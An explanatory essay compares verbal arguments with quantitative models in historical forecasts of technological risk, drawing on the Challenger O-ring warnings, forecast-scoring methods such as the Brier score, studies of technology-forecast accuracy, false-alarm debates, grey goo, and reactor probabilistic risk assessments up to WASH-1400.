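# Verbal arguments and quantitative models in past forecasts of technological risk

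## What are the two kinds of forecast, and how can they be scored?

A forecast of technological risk is a claim about what harm a technology may do, how likely that harm is and how soon it may happen. Governments and companies have relied on such forecasts when deciding whether to license a reactor, allow an experiment or ban a chemical. Some forecasters reason in words from how a machine works or how people behave, while others build a model and use it to calculate a number. The two methods have often given different answers about the same danger, and people still disagree about how much to trust each. In the recent debate about artificial intelligence, sceptics object that the most serious warnings are not based on a model.

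The Space Shuttle program provides a clear example of each kind. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. Starting with the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas sometimes eroded the primary rings. Thiokol modelled the process and calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with simulated erosion of 0.095 inch still held pressure. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that NASA had approved further flights on the basis of that margin.

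In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a shuttle booster's nozzle joint that had flown in April and found that the primary O-ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inch. The backup ring had held, with some erosion. On 31 July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned the company's vice president of engineering in writing that the same thing could happen in a field joint, which connects the booster's main segments (Boisjoly's memo to R. K. Lund, 1985). He was worried because the metal parts of a field joint moved apart under pressure faster than the backup ring could follow. He called the result a "jump ball", and failure "a catastrophe of the highest order". Six months later, on 28 January 1986, a field joint leaked and Challenger broke up about a minute after lift-off, killing its crew.

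Boisjoly was right and the model was wrong, but one pair can't settle which method is better. It does show what each consists of.

### Telling the kinds apart

A *verbal argument* is a forecast based on reasons stated in words (a mechanism, an analogy, an incentive), without computation. A *quantitative model* is an explicit set of equations, rules or fitted trends that turns stated inputs into a numerical forecast. A verbal argument can include figures. Boisjoly put no numbers through a formula, but he had the 0.171 inch figure and the results of Thiokol's bench tests, in which a ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds and a ring at 50°F had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

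Numbers about risk come from several quite different places, and people often confuse them.

A *mechanistic model* uses the physical or causal laws that govern a thing to calculate how it will behave. Part of Thiokol's erosion model was mechanistic, because the engineers used thermodynamics to calculate the heat where a jet of gas struck the ring.

*Trend extrapolation* means continuing a measured trend, with or without any idea of why it holds. Thiokol did much the same when it calculated from the heat how much rubber would be lost. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, described the method in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. The engineers had drawn a straight line through a logarithmic plot of data on a similar material, and so took erosion to vary as the 0.58 power of the heat. Some data points were twice the fitted value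 and others half of it. Erosion of 0.180 inch, twice the calculated 0.090, would therefore not have been surprising, and the test ring had been shown to hold only at 0.095. The 0.090 figure also contained a *model error*, an error that comes from a wrong or incomplete model and not from wrong inputs, because it assumed that the primary ring would seal.

In a *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), analysts list the ways a system can fail and combine the probabilities of the component failures. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a joint has two seals that each fail on one flight in 100. If the failures are independent, both seals fail on one flight in 10,000, but if whatever unseats the primary seal also unseats the backup, both fail on close to one flight in 100. The estimate therefore depends largely on whether the failures are independent. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre had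 warned since the late 1970s that the shuttle's booster joint opened under pressure and could disengage the backup seal, yet NASA listed the seal as redundant until December 1982. Analysts have used PRA heavily on nuclear reactors, where a standard output is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the fuel.

A *subjective probability* is a person's degree of belief expressed as a number. It may rest on a model, a verbal argument or neither. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. For the main engines alone, Feynman collected estimates of 1 in 100,000 from management, 1 in 10,000 from the manufacturer's engineers, 1 in 300 from engineers at Marshall and 1 or 2 in 100 from an outside consultant. All of these figures look like results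 of a calculation, but NASA referred to "engineering judgment" when it defended its confidence in the Shuttle.

Most real forecasts combine a quantitative model with verbal arguments. A range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. That is a *base rate*, the frequency of an event among comparable past cases, and using it to forecast is a very simple model. But somebody has to pick the *reference class*, the set of past cases that are comparable. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew. Feynman adjusted the rate by verbal argument. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100.

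A mixed forecast counts as verbal or quantitative depending on which part produced its conclusion. One test is whether the conclusion would change if the numbers were different. If Thiokol had calculated a maximum erosion of 0.120 inch, its stated case for flying would have failed, so that case came from a model. Boisjoly would have reached the same conclusion if the ring had eroded by 0.150 inch instead of 0.171, so his was a verbal argument, and writing "50%" in place of "jump ball" would not have changed that. The test is harder to apply when someone built a model to support a view they already held.

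### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts stated as probabilities are straightforward to check if there are enough of them. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a forecast of "30% chance of rain". The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which is the average of $(f-o)^2$, where $f$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

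Suppose it rains on three days out of ten.

| Forecaster | Three wet days | Seven dry days | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the same every day | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Tries to tell the days apart | 80% | 80% on one, 10% on six | 0.082 |
| Is certain that it will stay dry | 0% | 0% | 0.30 |

In the middle row, three errors of 0.04, one of 0.64 and six of 0.01 add up to 0.82, which divided by ten gives 0.082. Calibration alone is not enough to judge a forecaster, because the one in the top row is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella.

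The score comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His own example had ten actual forecasts with rain on three occasions. They scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a constant 30%. (He counted the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his figures are double the modern ones.) He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by shading their real opinion. If the true chance of an event is $p$, the expected score works out as

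$$(f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster has no control over the last term, and the first vanishes only when $f=p$. Honesty pays.

The Brier score gives little reward for accuracy when $p$ is tiny. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, takes an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000 and compares a forecast of 1 in 400 with a forecast of zero. The avoidable errors are 0.0015 squared and 0.001 squared, so the forecast of zero scores better on average, even though it rules out something that will eventually happen and the other forecast is only too high by a factor of two and a half. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, make the related complaint that Brier scores give too much weight to questions with a high base rate. Jewson proposes scoring forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under that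 rule, a forecast of zero earns an infinite penalty, but only once the event occurs. If the record contains no disasters, a forecast of zero still gets the best score under either rule.

### Why rare disasters are hard to score

The expected number of events equals the rate times the exposure. By mid-January 1986 the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. At the engineers' estimate of 1 loss in 100 flights, the expected number of losses over those flights was 0.24, and the chance of having none was 79%. At management's estimate of 1 in 100,000, the expected number was 0.00024, and the chance of having none was almost 100%. Counting losses over 24 flights could therefore hardly distinguish between the two estimates, although they differed a thousandfold. Feynman used the same multiplication to show that, at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to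 lose only one.

A clean record does set a limit on the rate, though a loose one. If each trial carries a risk $p$, the chance of no events in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. The 3 is $\ln 20$, rounded up slightly.

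Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. They give it for $n$ above 30, so it is only approximate for the Shuttle's 24 flights. For those flights, $3/n$ is 12.5%, and the exact calculation gives just under 12%. Twenty-four flights without a loss were therefore compatible with losing more than one Shuttle in nine. It would have taken about 300 flights without a loss to rule out the engineers' 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to show that the risk was no higher than management's figure.

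The limit is a worst case, not an estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe a hospital that moves 100 low-risk patients to ordinary beds and sees no harm. The risk could be as high as 3%, but it could also be close to zero. As a single best guess they propose roughly $2/(5n)$, which gives 1 in 60 for 24 flights. The formulas also assume that the next trial resembles the earlier ones. Challenger's last launch did not, because its joints were at 31°F and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F.

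A single accident sharply changes which risk estimate the flight record supports. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at a risk of 1 in 100 and 0.025% at 1 in 100,000, so a loss favours the higher estimate by a ratio of almost 900. The 24 earlier flights without a loss had favoured management's figure of 1 in 100,000 by a ratio of less than 1.3.

Waiting for an accident to score a forecast risks serious harm, so it makes sense to check something that happens more often. Thiokol's model gave a maximum erosion depth of 0.090 inch, which could be checked after every flight, and a check seven months before the Challenger accident found deeper erosion. A vaguer reassurance would have been harder to prove wrong. People still have to interpret the near miss correctly. NASA officials took each flight that survived erosion as evidence that erosion was tolerable, and Feynman likened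 this to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette.

### Forecasts that resist checking

Most historical forecasts are in worse shape than the Shuttle's. Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to find out how accurate forecasts at a range of ten years or more had been. He looked for existing studies that had scored large collections of them, and commissioned a follow-up from the researchers behind one of the more transparent. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of it. (Open Philanthropy added in March 2023 that further long-range results had since come out.)

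Vague wording was the first obstacle to scoring. Forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Others that year expected "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000. That could mean one universal vaccine, one vaccine against several diseases, or wide use of several vaccines, and whether the forecast came true depends on which meaning is used.

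Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which matters because being right half the time is a good result for forecasts made with 50% confidence and a bad one for forecasts made with 90%. There was usually no baseline, such as a simple continuation of the existing trend or a poll of educated people at the time, to show whether the forecasts were hard to get right. Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that, as far as he could tell, the people who ran or funded even the best-known long-range exercises had never checked the forecasts.

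Vague wording is a bigger problem for verbal arguments than for quantitative models, because a model has to produce a definite quantity. Both kinds of forecast can omit how confident the forecaster was. For example, "at most 0.090 inch" gives a precise maximum depth but doesn't indicate how likely the figure was to be wrong.

Warnings are also hard to score because people may act on them. Boisjoly's memo warned of what would follow "if we do not take immediate action". If Thiokol had stopped the flights and redesigned the joint, no Shuttle would have been lost to it, and his memo might now look alarmist. A *self-defeating forecast* is a warning that leads people to prevent what it predicts. A *false alarm* is a warning of a harm that would not have occurred even without precautions. No disaster follows in either case, so telling them apart takes evidence of what would have happened without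 precautions, such as the outcome in a place that took none, or an inspection confirming that the fault existed.

Boisjoly's warning was also a *conditional forecast*, which says what will follow if a stated condition holds. If the condition never comes about, the outcome can't refute the forecast. Anyone who has a model's equations can partly solve this problem by rerunning them with the inputs that did occur and comparing the result with events. A verbal argument can't be rerun, though a critic can still test its steps separately.

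Forecasters can also add a condition after a forecast has failed. If people used the forecast without that condition, it ought to be scored without it. After the nozzle ring eroded by 0.171 inch, NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, explained that 0.090 was the maximum only if the primary ring sealed, which this one had not, so the model had not failed. But NASA had cleared later launches using a problem report from March 1984 that gave 0.090 inch as the maximum possible, without that condition. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, argued to Mulloy that the nozzle result should have made the field-joint analysis suspect as well, and her argument was stronger than his.

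Selective memory then distorts whatever record is left. Muehlhauser noticed that most arguments about long-range forecasting were anecdotal, with believers listing old predictions that look prescient and doubters listing embarrassing ones. Boisjoly's memo is a correct warning that people remember. Engineers also write worried memos about parts that go on to work well, but presidential commissions don't publish those. To compare verbal arguments with models fairly, somebody has to collect the forecasts before looking up the outcomes.

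## What do studies of many past forecasts and warnings show?

Several research groups have collected large numbers of past forecasts and compared them with what happened. Most of the collections cover forecasts of when a new technology would exist or how much it would cost, and a few cover warnings of harm. In the technology studies, forecasters who extended a measured trend were usually more accurate than panels of experts, though this may be partly because their subjects were easier to predict. The studies of warnings contradict each other, mainly because the researchers chose different cases.

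### Trends against expert panels

The largest of these projects began as a job for the US Department of Defense. Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, took forecasts from published documents, recorded nine attributes of each, including its method, time horizon and field, and checked whether and when the predicted event had happened. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported the results for about 300 forecasts. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones.

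Carie Mullins, one of the analysts, then enlarged the sample. Her team drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts based on numerical trends again did best, but the team could not use the attributes to predict which forecasts would succeed.

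In the first study, expert panels produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, even if the date was wrong. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This would matter a good deal for risk, because whether a disaster will happen is usually a more important question than when.

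That result did not hold in the long-range study that Muehlhauser commissioned. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took forecasts made at least ten years ahead from 16 documents on subjects from space travel to population, and her team verified 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the forecast date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

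| Method | Forecasts verified | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert sourcing | 61 | 16% |

(The table omits 15 forecasts made by other methods.)

The table compares a handful of documents as much as it compares methods. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study by RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. The forecast of "general immunization" by 2000 came from the same study. All 37 qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA report. Among the quantitative trend forecasts, the success rate was 68% for another NASA report and 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture. The lead of quantitative trends over models and over qualitative trends was also small enough to be chance, so Mullins's data give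 no good reason to think that quantitative trend forecasts are more accurate than qualitative ones.

Nor did the experts do best on whether an event would happen. In the sample that Mullins used for her statistics, 19 of 58 expert forecasts described something that came about within 23 years of the stated date, against 52 of 78 for quantitative trends. When the experts were right about the event, they missed the date by ten years on average, nearly twice the error of the trend forecasts. Usually the event came sooner than they had expected. (Sometimes it had come already. The RAND panel expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, and the bazooka dates from 1942.)

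Mullins also concluded that every method did better than an uninformed guess, which she expected to succeed 21% of the time, but the expert forecasts scored below 21%. Her test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing. It didn't show this for the experts, and she wrongly took that as evidence that they were better. The 21% is also doubtful, because it assumes a guesser who picks a year at random, and Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy, didn't find such baselines convincing.

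### How the scoring rules change the result

Published success rates for long-range forecasts range from 14% to 76%. The high figure comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) by Kott and Perconti, two officials at the US Army Research Laboratory. They took 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four grading each forecast. The average grade was 0.76. Kott and Perconti report that Fye and colleagues had found success rates of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for those beyond ten years.

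Much of the gap probably comes from how the studies graded forecasts. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any developed country had built and tested it, put it on sale or tried it in the field at any time before 2020. Fye and colleagues required the event to fall near a particular date. Kott and Perconti also dropped statements that were too vague to grade. When a forecaster had written that something was possible if research went well, they graded the forecast as a flat statement that it would exist, which can lower a careful forecaster's score as easily as it raises a bold one's.

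They didn't count new technologies that nobody had forecast, and they thought this might be their most serious limitation. It is a very large limitation for studying risk, because every forecast on a list can be correct even if the list leaves out the weapon that wins the next war.

Studies also disagree on whether forecasts are less accurate over longer horizons. In Mullins's long-range sample, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded slightly more often (37%) than those for ten years ahead (34%). The 30% allowance helps long forecasts, since it gives a ten-year forecast three years' leeway on each side and a thirty-year forecast nine. But Fye and colleagues used the same allowance and still found that success fell steeply as the horizon lengthened.

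### Easy subjects and bad assumptions

Kott and Perconti's forecasters did much better on sensing, communication and computing, where their forecasts averaged 0.87, than on vehicles, armour and weapons, where they averaged 0.65.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had already found the same split in an older list. In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought "very likely" by 2000. Albright had eight judges rate each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?") and counted an average of 2 or better as right. About 45 of the 100 passed. The share was about 80% in computers and communication and below about half in every other field. The judges gave some of their best marks to the pervasive use of computers in business and to satellites that broadcast directly to homes.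 They gave poor marks to human hibernation for months at a time and to mining with nuclear explosives.

Albright's explanation is that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, and continued to do so. Kahn and Wiener made their list without a model, yet they did well where there was a trend to follow. This complicates any ranking of methods, because quantitative forecasts may score well partly by dealing with more predictable things. A forecaster can fit a curve only if measurements exist, and a curve fits best where change is steady.

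Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers more charitable readings of that sentence but rejects them. The book has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which Kahn and Wiener gave chances of up to about 83%, so they must have given the main list higher chances than that. If they had put 90% on each of the hundred innovations on the main list, their Brier score would have been 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by putting 50% on each.

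In *Forecasting: An Appraisal for Policy-Makers and Planners* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher reviewed decades of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He found that a forecaster's core assumptions mattered more than the technique, and that an elaborate model did not make up for wrong assumptions. He used the term "assumption drag" for keeping an assumption after the facts have changed, as when American population forecasters went on assuming low birth rates after the baby boom had begun.

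Forecasting from a fitted curve also depends on a core assumption, that whatever drove the trend will keep driving it. Researchers have tested this less than one might expect. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched for work from 1990 to 2022 that extrapolated trends in the performance of a technology. From 5,498 records, they selected 25 studies. Each study had to describe its method and data clearly and check its forecasts against data held back from the curve fitting. From these 25 studies, the reviewers could not tell whether newer machine-learning methods forecast better than the old growth curves.

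Relying on trends does not guarantee accurate forecasts either. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is known for extending exponential curves into the future, but Luu, a programmer who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

### A closer match: the cost of energy

The fairest comparison between experts and models concerns the cost of energy technology, because both forecast the same quantities for the same year. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) covers six technologies whose future costs experts had earlier estimated as ranges. It compares those estimates, and forecasts made with four simple models from various past starting years, with actual costs in 2019.

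The models came in two families. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

$$C = a\,x^{-b},$$

where $C$ is the cost of a unit, $x$ is the number of units that manufacturers have ever made, and $a$ and $b$ come from past data. Each doubling of $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost simply falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two agree whenever production grows at a steady rate, because $x$ is then proportional to $e^{gt}$ and the cost to $e^{-bgt}$.

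*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting laws on past data for 62 technologies. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, gave the best forecasts. For batteries, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that the price falls 28% per doubling and that production grows 60% a year. Growth of 60% a year is 0.68 of a doubling, and $0.72^{0.68}$ is 0.80, so the price should fall by about 20% a year.

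The models forecast 2019 costs more accurately than the experts did. The actual cost fell inside the models' 5th-to-95th percentile range much more often than inside the experts', and the models' middle estimate was closer for five of the six technologies. But CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, also reports that both sets of forecasts were too high for five of the six. The models' forecasts were based only on the past rate of progress, and actual progress was faster. Meng and her colleagues warned against concluding that models are better in general, because they had compared only six related technologies over ten years at most.

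Experts have also underestimated how quickly battery prices would fall. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which together implied a battery price of about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024.

These results count against experts' numerical forecasts, but not necessarily against verbal arguments, because an expert's number may not be based on one. Wright's law also requires a production history, so expert forecasts may be the only ones available for a technology that nobody has yet sold.

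One recent method avoids this problem by asking experts easier questions about a technology's design. Sievert and colleagues (2024) had experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how far manufacturers must adapt them for each customer, then estimated its costs using the learning rates of existing technologies with similar ratings. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the resulting cost ranges for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

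### From arrival dates to harm

Nearly all of these studies score forecasts of when a technology arrives or what it costs, not what damage it does. Someone could have correctly predicted the year of the first commercial reactor without knowing how often reactors would have accidents. Seven of the 24 environmental forecasts in Mullins's sample succeeded, but 24 forecasts are too few to support much of a conclusion.

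Forecasts of a technology's effects are probably less accurate than forecasts of its arrival. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of a technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. Expertise in the particular field didn't improve accuracy. If Wise's result still holds, the success rates above overstate the accuracy of risk forecasts.

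### Warnings that proved right

The best-known collection of warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Its 14 case studies, written by experts, cover hazards to workers, the public and the environment from 1896 to 2000. In many of these cases, governments received a warning and did little.

Asbestos is the classic case of a correct warning made without a quantitative model. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers, and pointed to the sharp, glass-like particles visible under a microscope. She had no dose-response model and no useful mortality statistics, so she relied on a mechanism and some sick workers. Britain did not ban the last commercial type of asbestos until 1999.

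Cases like this prove that officials have ignored sound warnings, with terrible consequences, but they don't show how often warnings are sound. The agency wanted to know whether governments could have acted early enough to prevent harm, so it looked at cases where harm had occurred, and a warning about something harmless had little chance of getting into the book.

### The search for false alarms

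Some supporters of precaution noticed this gap and looked for the missing cases. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature on science policy and interviewed experts on regulation to find "regulatory false positives", cases in which a government had regulated a minor or non-existent risk. They found 88 alleged examples and accepted only four: saccharin, food irradiation, the American swine flu scare of 1976, and southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. The rest, in their view, were real risks, open questions, alarms that had never led to regulation, or regulations that had replaced one risk with another. Hansen and Tickner repeated these findings in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency's second volume in 2013, and acknowledged that most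 of the agency's own cases were ignored warnings.

The 88 cases came from complaints about regulation, not a sample of warnings, so the four false alarms among them don't imply a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The four could not include false alarms that governments rightly ignored, and they also exclude the cases that remain unresolved. Illness can reveal a real hazard, but a false alarm produces only a continued absence of harm. Such a record, like the Shuttle's 24 safe flights, only limits how large the risk can be, so many of the unresolved cases may never be settled.

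Critics objected that Hansen and colleagues had classified some highly uncertain risks as "real" on weak grounds, for instance because nobody knew of a safe level of exposure. In other cases, the critics said, the researchers had treated regulators' deliberate worst-case assumptions as findings. A stricter standard of proof would move more of the 88 out of the "real" group, but many of those would become open questions rather than false alarms.

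Aaron Wildavsky came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *But Is It True?* (1995). Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, had argued that societies often do better by recovering from mishaps than by trying to prevent them all. He and his students reviewed the scientific evidence behind well-known American scares, including the contaminated cranberries of 1959, the chemical dump at Love Canal, and Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. He judged most of the alarms false, unproven or greatly exaggerated.

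Asbestos shows how the two sides could disagree so completely, because each was assessing a different risk. The European agency wrote about people who had breathed thick dust at work for years, while Wildavsky wrote about whether insulation in the walls and ceilings of American schools endangered pupils. Asbestos can kill miners and still pose very little risk to a child in a classroom, so whether "the asbestos warning" was right depends on which claim one scores.

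Invented numbers can show how the choice of cases affects the result. Suppose people issue 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are correct, and governments ignore half of the correct ones. A researcher who starts from known disasters and looks for ignored warnings will find 50 cases, all correct. Another who starts from famous panics will find mostly false warnings, because 900 of the 1,000 were wrong. Both can report their cases accurately, but they would need a full list of warnings to find that 10% were correct, and Wildavsky and the European researchers had no such list.

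Even knowing what share of warnings prove correct would not settle how far to heed them. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) proposes judging a forecast by whether it leads to better decisions, rather than by its accuracy alone. If one warning in ten is correct, precautions against all ten are still worth taking as long as they work and their total cost is less than the harm from the one real danger. Part of Wildavsky's complaint was that people had not counted those costs.

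### Grey goo

Authors sometimes withdraw a warning before events have tested it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular-scale machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If each took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one assembler would become more than 68 billion in ten hours ($2^{36}$), and within two days the assemblers would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of raw material first. Drexler warned that tough, self-copying machines might escape, outcompete plants and bacteria, and reduce the living world to dust. The scenario became known as "grey goo".

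This was a verbal argument, even though it used arithmetic. If copying took an hour instead of 1,000 seconds, the assemblers would outweigh the Earth in about a week instead of two days, and the warning would be the same. The argument depended on the engineering premise that people would have reason to build machines that could copy themselves using whatever was around them.

Drexler later gave up that premise. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that industry would have no use for such machines. A small factory could make the parts for another while bolted to a bench and running on chemicals that don't occur in nature, so it would stop if it broke loose. Someone could in principle build a free-living replicator on purpose, but it would be difficult. They thought people should worry more about new weapons.

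It is too early to count grey goo as a false alarm. Drexler's 1986 forecast depended on a kind of assembler that nobody has built, so neither it nor the 2004 argument has been tested. He changed his mind because he found a weak step in his own reasoning. The phrase "grey goo" was harder to withdraw than the argument, and in 2004 he said he wished he had never used it.

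## Did reactor risk models foresee nuclear accidents better than their critics?

Unlike grey goo, reactor accidents have happened, and both engineers and critics had made forecasts before most of them. The engineers calculated how often reactor fuel would melt, while the critics argued in words that it would melt in ways the engineers had not imagined. The engineers were better at finding a reactor's weak points than people who had relied on judgement alone, but they claimed to know the odds far more precisely than they did. The critics were right that the engineers claimed too much precision, though they rarely gave odds of their own.

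### How a PRA works

A probabilistic risk assessment starts from an *initiating event*, something that disturbs the normal running of the plant. Take a small leak in a cooling pipe, and suppose (all the numbers here are invented) that a reactor has one every 100 years on average. Two emergency pumps should then start, and either can keep the fuel covered with water. If neither runs, the operators must find another way to get water in, and they fail one time in ten. An *event tree* follows the leak forwards through each possibility:

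| Pumps | Operators | Result | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one runs | Not needed | Fuel stays cool | Almost 1 in 100 |
| Both fail | Find other water in time | Fuel stays cool | 9 in 10 million |
| Both fail | Do not find it in time | Core damage | 1 in 10 million |

The chance that both pumps fail comes from a second diagram, a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose each pump fails one time in 100. As with the Shuttle joint's two seals, both fail one time in 10,000 if the failures are independent. The last row is then 1/100 × 1/10,000 × 1/10. The analyst does the same for every other initiating event on the list, then adds up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency.

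Now suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on each. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Both pumps now fail in about one leak out of 900, and core damage is eleven times as likely. Suppose also that in one leak out of 100 the operators misread a gauge, switch the pumps off and don't notice until too late. The core damage frequency rises to about 1 in 10,000, about 110 times the first answer. The estimate rose because the analyst included two more things that could go wrong, even though the pumps are as reliable as before.

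Real analysts have made the same mistake. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, describes a 1966 General Electric assessment that gave its reactors a one-in-a-million chance per year of catastrophic failure. The company assumed that each of three major subsystems would fail once in 100 years and multiplied the three probabilities. Raju also applies this reasoning to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where a tsunami in 2011 disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion.

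### The Reactor Safety Study

Before the 1970s, nobody had produced a believable figure for the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts and settled on about 1 in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Some experts refused to give a number because they thought it was unknowable. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history written for the nuclear regulator, reports that a contractor tried to calculate the chance in the 1960s and got between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. The AEC rightly concluded that such numbers would not reassure anyone.

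In 1972 the AEC, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, appointed Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a more thorough attempt to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. The work took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. Before they finished, Congress moved regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. The study is usually called by its report number, WASH-1400.

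The team analysed two American plants in detail and estimated that a reactor would have a core melt once in 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, that meant one every 200 years. The summary put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five either way, so the upper end for a core melt would be about once in 4,000 years per reactor. American reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a melt. That record could rule out few melt rates below one in 70 reactor-years, so almost all of the reassurance came from the model.

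The team calculated that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant. It estimated that, across 100 reactors, the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people was 1 in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. This estimate counted only deaths soon after the accident, not later cancers. The team conceded that nobody could prove its list of possible accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would change the overall risk much.

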